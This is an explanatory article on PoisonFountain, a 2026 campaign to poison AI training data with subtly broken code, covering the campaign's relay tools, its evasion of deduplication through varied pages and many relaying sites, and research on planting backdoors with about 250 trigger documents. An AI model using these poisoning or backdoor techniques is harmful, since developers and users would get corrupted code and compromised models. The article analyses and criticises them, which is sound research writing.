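# PoisonFountain: the 2026 campaign to poison AI training data with flawed code

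## What PoisonFountain is and how AI training data is collected

PoisonFountain is an anonymous campaign that tries to damage AI language models by contaminating the text they learn from. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their abilities from patterns in an enormous collection of writing and computer code called training data. Much of it comes from the public web, where programs called crawlers automatically visit pages and copy their contents. PoisonFountain supplies a practically endless stream of pages of code with deliberate errors, and asks website owners to put them where crawlers will find them. The organisers think future models will get worse if enough of these pages end up in training data. Putting material into a model's training data to damage or steer the model is called data poisoning.

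On 12 January 2026, the technology news site Futurism reported that the campaign had launched the week before, and quoted part of the statement of purpose on its website. In the statement, the organisers say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Hinton is a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, and he has become one of its best-known critics. The organisers then write: "In response to this threat we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." That aim is the organisers' own, and someone can share Hinton's judgement about the danger while wanting safer models rather than worse ones.

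A project insider quoted by Futurism favours sabotage over regulation, arguing that the technology has already spread across the world, so nobody can stop its advance and only weapons are left. But a poisoned page can only affect models whose developers collect their data after the page appears, not models already in circulation. The campaign could therefore at most spoil or slow the next models, without reversing the spread the insider describes. Some sympathisers settle for that. In atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a discussion thread on the technology forum Hacker News from 11 January, a user called bmacho argued that a period of worse AI would buy time for more serious action.

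The organisers ask visitors to "assist the war effort by caching and retransmitting this poisoned training data", in text that another user copied into atomic128's thread. A website owner does this by adding links that are hidden from human visitors but that a crawler may follow to poisoned pages. Spreading the pages over many ordinary websites makes them harder to block, because a developer can block one address quickly but would have more trouble with thousands of unrelated ones.

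A Reddit community, r/PoisonFountain, recruits helpers, and a blog post and an article on the Japanese site Gigazine brought the campaign new readers in April 2026. The campaign's stated aim is to serve crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. That averages about 12 megabytes a second, which a fast home internet connection could carry. A terabyte holds roughly a trillion characters of plain text, or some 250 billion tokens (the word-pieces that language models work in) by the usual rule of thumb of four characters to a token. The largest pretraining collections contain tens of trillions of tokens, so at that rate the campaign would serve as much text as one of them in a few months.

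The aim requires modest engineering but a huge quantity of text. The total counts every page served, including repeat downloads of the same page and pages that developers discard before training a model.

### Who runs it

The founders have not given their names. Futurism reported that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies, but its claim came from a single unnamed source who had spoken to another news outlet, The Register. Futurism's article gives no names, employers or documents to support the claim. The description of the founders as worried industry insiders therefore comes from the founders themselves and someone who speaks for them.

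Readers were divided on whether to believe the insider claim. In atomic128's Hacker News thread, the user pama thought the project made little sense for 2026 unless it was a disguised way of collecting training data or the work of people out of touch with the field. Another user, dragonwriter, hinted that industry veterans who own shares in the existing companies might not mind a campaign that made life harder for newcomers. Both remarks are guesswork. The insider claim would matter most if the founders had used private knowledge of how the companies clean their data, but the method as publicly described requires no such knowledge, and anyone who had read the published research on data poisoning could have come up with it.

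It is harder to tell whether the campaign has kept its momentum. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement in August 2026, but it does not name PoisonFountain. The movement also includes people who use quite different methods, such as artists who alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade so that image models learn the wrong things from them. The article is therefore poor evidence that PoisonFountain's website and community were still active by then.

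A second Reddit community, r/poisonai, is also easy to confuse with PoisonFountain because its name and mood are similar. It is a separate group with a different technique. Its members post false stories for AI systems to repeat.

### From web page to language model

A user called SpicyLemonZest pasted a sample of the campaign's output into atomic128's thread. The sample was a satellite program that calculates the radius of an orbit by subtracting the satellite's altitude from the Earth's radius, when it should add them. Suppose a small gardening website has agreed to pass on a page containing this program.

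A crawler starts from a list of known addresses, downloads each page, pulls out the links and adds them to the list. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Others take copies from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose crawler, CCBot, collects pages for anyone to use. One of these crawlers collects the orbit page when it follows the hidden link on the gardening site.

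Poisoned text can also fail to enter the training data at all. Website owners can publish a file called robots.txt that lists what crawlers may and may not visit, though obeying it is voluntary. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an unaffiliated plugin by the developer elmuerte for the forum software Discourse, adds links to the campaign's pages to a forum and by default also lists those pages in robots.txt as off limits. Only crawlers that ignore the file then fetch the poison. This is fair if the purpose is to punish operators who break the rules, but if the purpose is to damage machine intelligence in general, it spares every developer who obeys them.

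A related kind of software, the tarpit, keeps a crawler busy with endless generated pages that link to one another. A tarpit wastes the crawler's time even if no model is trained on its pages, whereas a poisoned page works only if it remains in the data through all later processing and is used for training.

**Text extraction.** The crawler downloads pages as HTML, the markup used to write web pages, which includes menus, adverts and layout instructions. A program removes these and keeps what looks like the main text. Extraction tools designed for articles can strip the line breaks and indentation from code, or discard the code altogether. A page served as plain text is more likely to stay intact. AI developers get much of their training code from repositories on sites such as GitHub, where it comes with a history, a licence and often tests, all of which a lone program on a gardening site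 lacks.

**Removal of duplicates.** The web is full of copies, and developers remove them because repeats waste computation and encourage a model to memorise. Exact copies are easy: a program computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each page and deletes pages whose fingerprints match. For near-copies, a common method cuts each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and compares the two sets of runs. If A and B are the sets, their similarity is

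J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs the pages share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Comparing every pair of pages on the web would take forever, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It turns every run into a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number is equal to J, so repeating this with a hundred or so different numberings gives a good estimate from very little data.

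A campaign that sent out one fixed set of pages would lose nearly all its copies at this stage, since a thousand websites relaying the same page would leave only one. One user in atomic128's thread suggested that AI companies could download the poison themselves and use its hashes to delete bad data elsewhere. Someone in the thread also proposed finding the pages with a text-search pattern, but a user called tintor replied that this would not work, because a language model generates the pages and they differ greatly every time. This variety also weakens the hash proposal, since hashes of yesterday's pages do not help much with today's. Relaying sites can undo some of this advantage by repeating pages. *Discourse Poison Fountain* stores a set number of pages and serves them again for up to 24 hours before it fetches new ones, and this stage removes the repeats.

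A page made by lightly altering a real program, however, could be flagged as a copy of the original. If someone changes ten widely spaced words in a 500-word file with no repeated five-word runs, each change spoils five of the file's 496 runs. The two versions then share 446 of 546 distinct runs, so J is about 0.82. Developers often set the cut-off near 0.8. At that level, the program would keep one version and delete the other without checking which was correct.

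AI companies then filter the data, removing or rewriting unwanted material before training. TechRadar notes that they filter, clean and review their datasets long before these become part of a model, which makes a commercial system hard to poison. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or from blocked addresses. Small models then score the remaining pages for quality. In atomic128's thread, an anonymous Hacker News user, Ifkaluva, described a further step, saying that the big laboratories train trial models to predict whether a batch of data will improve performance, and keep what helps. Ifkaluva gave no source, but the practice is familiar in published research.

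The orbit page could easily score well on a filter that judges style, because it has sensible names, explanatory comments and a tidy layout. A filter would have to detect that the arithmetic is wrong, which requires running the program or reasoning about it.

A page that gets this far enters pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The developers' software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | the text before it) over the whole collection.

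The formula gives some idea of how much a planted error would affect the model's predictions. Suppose one context appears 1,000 times in the data, followed 990 times by the correct plus sign and 10 times by the wrong minus sign. The best-scoring prediction matches those frequencies: 99% for plus and 1% for minus. A model that writes the most probable symbol will write plus every time. Now suppose an obscure programming library appears only three times in good code and ten times in poisoned pages. The best-scoring prediction gives the wrong code a 77% probability. The effect therefore depends on the share of bad examples among all the examples that bear on the same point, so common knowledge is much better protected than rare knowledge.

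Real training is more complicated than this. Contexts rarely repeat word for word, and models generalise between similar ones, which could spread an error or let correct examples outweigh it. A model may also learn to recognise careless code and continue it with more careless code, while writing good code elsewhere. Only experiments can determine the net effect.

**Post-training.** After pretraining, developers train the model further on chosen examples, on people's ratings of its answers, or on tasks that a computer can check automatically. For programming, they often run the model's code against a set of tests and reward the model when it passes. Code that wrongly subtracted altitudes would fail any test that computed an orbit, so training would discourage the habit. Errors that the tests don't cover could remain. Poisoned pages have few direct ways into this stage because developers choose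 or construct the material, though they sometimes base new exercises on web text.

Users disputed how much protection this gives from the first day. In atomic128's thread, ej88 argued that most recent gains come from post-training and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still used the same pretrained base as the much older GPT-4o. If companies seldom repeat pretraining, poisoned pages have few chances to enter a model. Asked for the source of the GPT-5.2 claim, other users could trace it only to one analyst's post. The better reply came from orwin, who accepted that the poison can't reach post-training but pointed out that a base model becomes outdated. Sooner or later, a developer who wants a model to know about this year's software has to train on this year's web, which could then include the orbit page. At the very least, orwin thought, the poison makes cleaning the data more expensive.

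### Backdoors and general damage

*The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) distinguishes targeted attacks, which make a model produce outputs the attacker has chosen, from nontargeted attacks, which lower its overall performance. For example, a targeted attack could make a medical assistant give bad advice about one disease while its other advice stays sound.

The most studied kind of targeted attack is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might answer normally until a request contains a certain meaningless string of letters, and then produce gibberish. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques from the American research nonprofit MITRE, describes a backdoor as a vulnerability that an attacker embeds through the training data and activates later. PoisonFountain's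 stated aim is untargeted poisoning, which has no trigger. A model poisoned this way might make more arithmetic mistakes in any program it is asked to write.

The difference matters for the campaign because the experiment that inspired its founders planted a backdoor, using only 250 documents. The counting argument about plus and minus signs suggests why a backdoor might be much easier to plant. An attacker who invents a trigger can be fairly sure that no other page on the web contains it, so the model learns what follows that string only from the poisoned documents. A wrong sign in ordinary code competes with every correct program in the collection.

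Within hours of the campaign's appearance on Hacker News, a user called sigmar asked in atomic128's thread how constantly changing pages with no trigger could achieve any specific, measurable result, when the research behind the idea had worked so differently. Nobody there had an answer. Untargeted poisoning may still be possible, but we can infer very little from the figure of 250 documents about how many faulty programs it would take.

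### Training and retrieval

A model can also repeat something false from the web without having learned it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how creators try to keep AI crawlers away from their work, distinguishes training from the live fetching of content. Live fetching, or retrieval, means looking up web pages when someone asks a question and giving the text to the model along with the question. This does not change the model, so the next answer may well be right once the false page is taken down, whereas an error learned in training stays until further training removes it.

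In June 2026, for example, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI-generated results falsely said that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributed this partly to the software muddling several sources together and partly to r/poisonai, whose members had made Vance's death from rabies a running joke. DuckDuckGo relies on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but the joke could appear in the results simply because the search found it, even if none of those companies had trained on it.

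Website owners can now at least state separate preferences for training AI models on their pages and for feeding those pages to a model to answer a question. A reply to *Discourse Poison Fountain* reproduces robots.txt text from Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between many websites and their visitors. The text labels the first use "ai-train" and the second "ai-input". The sample file disallows training and omits "ai-input", which under Cloudflare's terms neither grants nor withholds permission for that use.

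PoisonFountain is aimed at AI training, but its pages could also reach users through retrieval. If a programming assistant searched the web for help with satellite orbits, it might fetch the faulty program and pass its wrong minus sign on to the user. The error would then have come from a search result, so a screenshot of it would not be evidence that any model had been damaged, though the user might reasonably think it was.

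## What the poisoned pages contain and how websites pass them on

The faulty satellite program in atomic128's Hacker News thread is short enough to check by hand. It is a piece of Python code that calculates how large the Earth looks from orbit. From a satellite the Earth appears as a disc, and a line from the satellite to the edge of the disc just grazes the planet's surface. That line, the Earth's radius R at the point where it touches, and the line from the satellite to the Earth's centre form a right-angled triangle. The longest side is R + h, where h is the satellite's altitude, so the angle between the middle of the disc and its edge is

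θ = arcsin(R / (R + h)).

With the Earth's true mean radius of 6371 km and an altitude of 550 km, this gives arcsin(6371/6921), or about 67.0°.

The poisoned version sets the radius at 7381 km, the true figure with two digits changed, and subtracts the altitude instead of adding it. At an altitude of 550 km, the formula becomes arcsin(7381/6831). The fraction is greater than 1, and no angle has a sine greater than 1, so the program stops with an error.

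The explanatory comment above the calculation has different mistakes. It correctly adds the altitude, so it contradicts the code below it. But its formula uses a percent sign, Python's remainder operator, instead of a division sign. Its worked example gives arcsin(6470/6920) as 67.4° instead of 69.2°. The phrase "half-angle" has become "half+angle". A human saboteur would have little reason to make that last change. It looks more like the work of software that swaps symbols without regard to their meaning, though one sample isn't enough to establish how the campaign makes its pages.

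The two mistakes in the code have quite different effects when they occur separately:

| Earth's radius | Altitude | Fraction | Result at 550 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6371 km (correct) | added (correct) | 0.921 | 67.0° |
| 7381 km | added (correct) | 0.931 | 68.5° |
| 6371 km (correct) | subtracted | 1.094 | program stops |
| 7381 km | subtracted | 1.081 | program stops |

The wrong sign is easy to notice because the program fails the first time anyone tries it at this altitude. With the wrong radius, the program runs without an error and returns a believable result that is 1.5° too large. An engineer who used that result to work out how much of a satellite's surroundings the Earth fills would get 31.7% instead of 30.5%.

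Whether an error is silent can also depend on the input. For a television satellite in geostationary orbit, about 35,786 km up, the poisoned program reports no error and returns −15.1° instead of the correct 8.7°. A person would see that a negative size is absurd, but a larger program might use the number in its next calculation.

Nobody runs the code during pretraining, so a model can learn from both errors that crash a program and silent errors that make its results wrong. If an AI assistant later writes a program that crashes, the user knows at once and can ask for a correction. A silent error can stay in finished software until someone checks the result against a known answer. Silent errors are also harder for a developer to find when cleaning training data, since running the program isn't enough.

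### What a larger sample contains

A fragment from January 2026 can't represent everything the campaign has sent out since. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the campaign's server during August. They classified 1,003 as code and 968 as prose, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. In January, the project insider quoted by Futurism had described the material as code with logic errors and other bugs, but by August about half of it was not code. The service's developer had announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June, so the material may well change again.

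Most of the prose looks like technical documentation. The researchers classified 50 of the prose pages, 41 as technical documentation and 7 as news reports.

Three of the researchers then read 322 pages closely, looking for four kinds of defect: calls to nonexistent API functions, misuse of real ones, false factual claims and broken logic. (An API is the set of functions that one piece of software offers for other programs to use.) They found at least one defect in 219 pages, or 68%. The rate was almost the same for code (109 of 164) and prose (110 of 158). Their judgements scored 0.92 for agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

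Some of the examples that Zhang and colleagues print would fail immediately. A Rust program tries to import JSONRPCErrorError, a name with its last word doubled, so it won't compile. Others fail silently. A Swift program contains only legal instructions, but the two halves of an if–else statement are swapped, so it records "nothing" whenever there is data to save. In the prose, one page recommends something for "Python 3.20+", a version that does not exist, and a baseball report has the "Fort Worth Astros" playing the Kansas City Royals. Another page has a phrase with its words out of order.

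The four categories don't separate silent errors from obvious ones, so there is no count of each. But few of the programs would fail at the first step. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.7% of the code follows the grammar of its programming language. Only 3.0% imports software that they could not find, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a public collection of real code.

Of the 164 programs, 109 are defective. About 95 misuse a real API and 93 contain broken logic, so at least 79 have both faults.

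Even so, three careful readers found no defects in about a third of the pages. The programs are also long, with a median of 130 lines compared with 66 in The Stack. If three lines of a 130-line program are wrong, the other 127 are still ordinary code that a model can learn from. Errors would therefore make up only a small part of the campaign's output.

The pages vary as much as the campaign's supporters say. Of the 2,000 responses, 98% were unique, and every defect the readers confirmed appeared only once in the sample. The parts that recurred were harmless: real function names, licence notices, and the names of real people and organisations. This suggests that the software alters genuine files, perhaps using a language model.

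The variety helps the pages survive the removal of duplicates, but it also means that no page reinforces the falsehoods in another. An attacker who wanted models to output the name "Fort Worth Astros" would repeat it thousands of times. PoisonFountain's pages could still teach models a general habit of careless work, since they are all careless, but they are badly suited to teaching any particular mistake.

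### How websites pass the pages on

A hidden link can lead straight to the campaign's server, but that one address is easy to block, so most of the tools relay the pages instead. The link then leads to an address on the participating site. When a crawler requests that address, the site fetches a new page from the campaign and serves it as its own, so the orbit program appears to come from the gardening website.

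According to Zhang and colleagues, the developer opened r/PoisonFountain in February 2026 and posted scripts there for Nginx and Apache, two common web-server programs, and for the hosting company Netlify. The developer also offered a copy of the service on Tor, a network that hides where a server is. All of these draw on the same server, which returns generated pages for every address a crawler requests. This includes robots.txt, so a crawler that checks that file for the site's rules receives poisoned text instead.

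Other people have built similar tools. *Discourse Poison Fountain* adds hidden links only for visitors who have not logged in, which spares a forum's regular members, and marks the links with a standard signal that search engines should not follow them. Its developer, elmuerte, also suggests that forum owners can block any visitor who requests several poisoned pages, because a person would never see the links. Blocking protects the forum but cuts the crawler off after a few pages, so an owner has to choose between getting rid of crawlers and feeding them more poisoned text.

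In March 2026 Austin Weeks released *Miasma*, a free program that combines the campaign's pages with a tarpit. It adds several links to each poisoned page, and these lead back to Miasma, which serves more poisoned pages. If every page has five new links, the first eight levels contain 1 + 5 + 25 + … + 78,125 = 97,656 pages. Weeks estimates that a trap of about this size sends each crawler 250 megabytes of compressed data, or around 2.5 kilobytes a page. To deliver a terabyte a day, the campaign would need 4,000 crawlers to go through the whole trap daily.

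Zhang and colleagues measured the same kind of growth in another tarpit, iocaine, by running a private copy and sending their own crawler into it. After 1,500 requests, the crawler still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. On an ordinary site with pages of similar size and the same number of links, it finished after 395 requests.

A third approach uses GitHub instead of websites. A tool called Slopinator packages poisoned code as software projects and uploads them there. In January, a user in atomic128's thread had wondered what would happen if someone uploaded a few thousand such projects. This puts the faulty code where AI developers already look for training material, but also where human programmers look for code to use.

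Few people seem to have adopted any of these tools. Zhang and colleagues looked at 45 Reddit threads that mention PoisonFountain and found about a dozen in which someone claimed to have put it on a website. They found the same claim about Miasma in four of seven threads. These counts cover only Reddit, and some people who use the tools may not say so, while others may claim to have installed them when they haven't.

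### The iocaine developer's criticism

Some of the sharpest early criticism of PoisonFountain came from Gergely Nagy, known online as algernon, who also wants to frustrate AI crawlers and develops a rival tool, iocaine. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reported that crawlers had been using nearly all of Nagy's bandwidth, and that by Nagy's account iocaine immediately stopped about 94% of the bot traffic. Nagy has an interest in defending iocaine, but most of the objections are about engineering, and anyone can check them.

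Nagy requested a page from the campaign on 11 January 2026 and examined the technical information sent with it. The campaign asks website owners to cache its pages, which means keeping a copy to serve again. Servers normally specify how long a copy stays valid, but this one did not. Nagy saw no good way to proceed, because a site that stored one page would give every crawler the same text, which would be useless as poison, while a site that stored nothing would have to ask the campaign for a new page at every request.

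The second choice puts the whole load on the campaign's server, which looked to Nagy like a single rented machine. Nagy's sites were getting more than 50 million requests a day, or nearly 600 a second. Nagy thought the server could probably handle that but would fail if ten more sites of the same size joined without caching. That would be over 6,000 requests a second. Few websites are nearly as busy as Nagy's, and a thousand small blogs might add very little. The server was still responding in August, when Zhang and colleagues collected their sample.

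Nagy also warned that a web server set up to relay requests in the most obvious way may pass visitors' private information to the campaign's anonymous operators. This can include the type of browser, the page the visitor came from, and sometimes the cookies that keep someone logged in. Most visitors who follow a hidden link are crawlers, for which this hardly matters, but a person who stumbled on the address could expose a login cookie.

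Nagy's broadest complaint was that the design does nothing for the website. Relaying pages adds traffic, because each page travels from the campaign to the site and then from the site to the crawler. A program such as iocaine generates nonsense on the spot and needs no outside server. Nagy argued that any owner can measure the load on a server, but nobody can measure whether the poison harms a model. Nagy also dismissed the pages as trivial to filter out.

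This last complaint partly misses the point, since PoisonFountain's organisers want to damage AI models and never promised to save bandwidth. Unlike PoisonFountain's pages, those from Nagy's iocaine consist of titles, links and strings of words, which waste a crawler's time but give a model almost nothing to learn. A website owner who mainly wants lower bills has good reason to choose iocaine, though someone who shares the campaign's aim might not.

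Later tools dealt with some of these problems. *Discourse Poison Fountain* reuses its stored pages, which reduces the load on the campaign's server. *Miasma* 0.1.13, an early release, already served poison along with links back to itself. By version 0.4.2, Weeks had added a cache, which is on by default, and a count of requests from each named crawler. Owners can use the count to see which bots visit most, but not what happened to the pages afterwards.

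A website can easily avoid the privacy problem by making its own request to the campaign instead of forwarding the visitor's. A short sample program that a supporter of the campaign posted in early February does this, so it passes on none of the visitor's details. However, it has no cache, so it contacts the campaign for every request.

Miasma and the Discourse plugin both still use PoisonFountain's server by default, though site owners can choose a different source. If that server closed, every site relying on it would run out of new poison at about the same time.

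### Risks to participating websites

Website owners who relay the pages are publishing material they haven't read. The campaign's instructions recommend forwarding the compressed data as it arrives, which saves work but means that the website never decompresses it. In atomic128's thread, the user hamburglar pointed out that this is a good way to end up hosting something that its real owner doesn't want to host. The anonymous operators could switch from faulty code to illegal pictures or malicious software, and every relaying site would distribute it. There is no sign that they have done so, but each of the 11 new versions reached the relaying sites without any action by the sites' owners.

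Elmuerte tells forum owners that they are trusting whatever the source generates and passing it on, but describes the plugin's default settings as making it "mostly harmless". The plugin accepts only text and delivers it as plain text, so a browser will display a malicious script without running it. Miasma also neutralises web-page code by default to stop browsers from running it. Weeks nevertheless says that Miasma has no connection with the campaign and can't guarantee that the contents are safe, and tells owners never to send human visitors to the poisoned pages.

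These precautions don't address the content of the pages. Some pages are false news reports, and the names of real people and organisations recur in the material. One critic of Miasma objected that poisoned code carried the names of Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, two of the programmers who created Tor. Anyone who found such a page through a search might think the errors were theirs, and the participating site would be hosting the page.

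Taking part may also hurt a site's search ranking. Google's spam policies forbid hidden links and say that sites which break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The rule is aimed mainly at people trying to manipulate rankings. Poisoned links have another purpose, but an automated check may not recognise the difference. Listing the poisoned pages in robots.txt keeps Google's crawler from reading them, but the crawler can still find the hidden links on the site's ordinary pages. In atomic128's thread, a user called mapontosevenths guessed that most sites taking part would vanish from Google, but didn't report that any had. Some owners of personal websites say they wouldn't mind, but a shop or a charity that depends on search traffic has much more to lose.

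Tarpits can also be expensive to run. A crawler that goes all the way through Miasma's trap uses 250 megabytes, so 1,000 such visits would use 250 gigabytes, and a single crawler operator can appear as many separate visitors by spreading its requests over thousands of addresses. Weeks recommends strict limits so that owners don't overload their own servers. The program can stop adding links beyond a certain depth and turn away requests when too many arrive at once. Weeks also disclaims responsibility for any retaliation by the companies whose crawlers are affected, and leaves it to owners to comply with the law and their hosting provider's rules.

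## Experiments that plant a hidden trigger

The scientific case for PoisonFountain rests mainly on one study, which its founders cite. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch on data containing up to 500 poisoned documents. They found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in every size of model they tried. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from AI) and the Alan Turing Institute.

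### How the 250-document study worked

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a set percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker needs a percentage of the data or only a fixed number of documents.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The largest was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, making eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they scattered 100,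 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they trained each version three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by several hundred randomly chosen tokens that look like gibberish in a mixture of languages. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because it shows up during pretraining. Researchers can reliably measure many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only after further training.

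The measure of success was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. If a model gave the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger added at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the writing becomes noticeably incoherent. A model that chose evenly among 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50.

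The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at all of them with 250, raising perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The timing also suggests that the number of poisoned documents determines whether the trigger works. In the runs with 250 documents, the trigger had almost no effect until about halfway through training. In the runs with 500, it began to work about a quarter of the way through. In both cases, the models had by then trained on roughly 125 poisoned documents.

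The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data was tiny, and it shrank as the models grew:

| Parameters | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

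The poison was about 22 times as dilute in the largest model's training data as in the smallest's, and the attack worked at least as well. But the researchers tried only three quantities of poison. The true minimum lies between 100 and 250 and could have risen within that range as the models grew, so the results support calling it "near-constant" but not constant.

### Why a few hundred documents are enough

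The counting argument about plus and minus signs also applies here. Suppose k poisoned documents contain the trigger and m clean documents happen to contain the same string. The best-scoring prediction is that gibberish follows the trigger with probability

k / (k + m).

If the attacker has invented the trigger, m is practically zero and the fraction is 1, however much clean text the collection holds. Commenters on Hacker News worked this out soon after the study appeared. LudwigNagasena wrote that the result was unsurprising, since even the largest models can learn a new pattern from 100 or 200 good examples. gliptic objected that developers normally give a model those examples separately, whereas here they were mixed with a huge amount of other text. wongarsu replied that none of that other text contains the trigger.

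For ordinary code, m is large and grows with the collection. A saboteur trying to make a model give a wrong line in a common routine a 10% probability would need one bad example for every nine good ones, however large the collection is. The share of bad examples therefore matters, and a bigger collection does protect the model because the saboteur needs more of them.

This explains why extra clean data hardly weakens a backdoor, but not why planting one takes more than 100 documents instead of one. Training changes a model in many small steps, each based on a batch of text. Souly and colleagues suspect that a certain number of separate steps must include poison, though they have not tested this. That would explain a result from their experiments with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, in which the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. When they packed more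 poisoned examples into each batch, it took more of them in total to plant the backdoor. Otherwise, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the researchers' best fit, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases, though they warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

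Adding clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on lists of numbers. A copy of the same model that was told to answer only in German had written 5,000 of these lists. Those lists contained no German, but every request for one mentioned the name Michael. When trained on them alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other people, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. When they removed the names from the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

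Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poison can't tell whether German goes with Michael or with lists of numbers. The clean lists rule out the second possibility. In a simplified mathematical model, the strength of the resulting behaviour is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values Clarke and colleagues use for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% on their own and 76% with the 100,000 clean ones.

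As the clean data grows without limit, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This closely resembles the 250-document result, but the formula describes the fine-tuning of small models and can't fully explain pretraining. In the experiments with number lists, the backdoor weakened again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. In Souly and colleagues' largest runs, the backdoor still formed even though nearly all batches must have contained no poisoned examples.

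### Whether the result applies to PoisonFountain

In the experiments, 250 documents were enough to compromise a model because they all taught the same response to the same unique string. PoisonFountain's pages have no such string, their errors differ from page to page, and they compete with many correct examples. The result is therefore weak support for the founders' inference that if 250 documents can compromise a model of any size, a campaign that hands out far more should do serious damage.

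Public code was full of bugs long before 2026, and models trained on GitHub were still useful, so an arbitrary set of 250 faulty programs is not enough to spoil a model.

Souly and colleagues' measurements also count against the inference. Someone planting a backdoor wants the model to otherwise perform normally so that nobody suspects anything, and the researchers checked that it did. They trained a Pythia model on five batches made up entirely of poison, about 5,000 text samples, followed by 995 clean batches, then gave it eight standard tests of language and reasoning. Four scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same, and none moved by more than one percentage point. For PoisonFountain, that result would be a failure. The test shows that a model can train on thousands of poisoned samples without getting worse in general, but it can't tell us what bad code does to a model, because the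 poison was competent German rather than faulty reasoning.

Some theory supports this. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. An attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of one class and gives those points the wrong label. If the neuron can adapt to the pattern, the trigger needs a strength proportional to π^(−1/4), so an attacker who uses 10,000 times less poison needs a trigger only ten times as strong. Accuracy on clean points changes by an amount on the order of π², so the same reduction in poison makes that change 100 million times smaller. In this setting, a small amount of poison can plant a backdoor while doing almost no general damage, though a language model is far more complicated than one neuron.

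PoisonFountain's pages could still share features that a model would recognise, because they come from the same software, which may produce recurring patterns such as the scrambled comments in the satellite program. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that a model would then link bad code to those patterns, and that the abundance of clean code without them would strengthen the link. Such a model would write bad code mainly when a request looked like one of the campaign's pages, so most users would never see it. This is conjecture, but that outcome would fall short of the campaign's aim of damaging models across the board.

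The researchers claim much less than the founders infer. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models, or holds for more complex behaviours such as inserting flaws into code or getting around safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. In a collection of 20 trillion tokens, 250 documents would also be about 77 times as dilute as in the study's largest run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside analysis, points out that the models learned to produce gibberish, not to steal data, and that this doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model anything as complex as data theft.

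People often cite the number without these qualifications. In the December 2026 article, Anand still told businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, without mentioning gibberish or the sizes tested.

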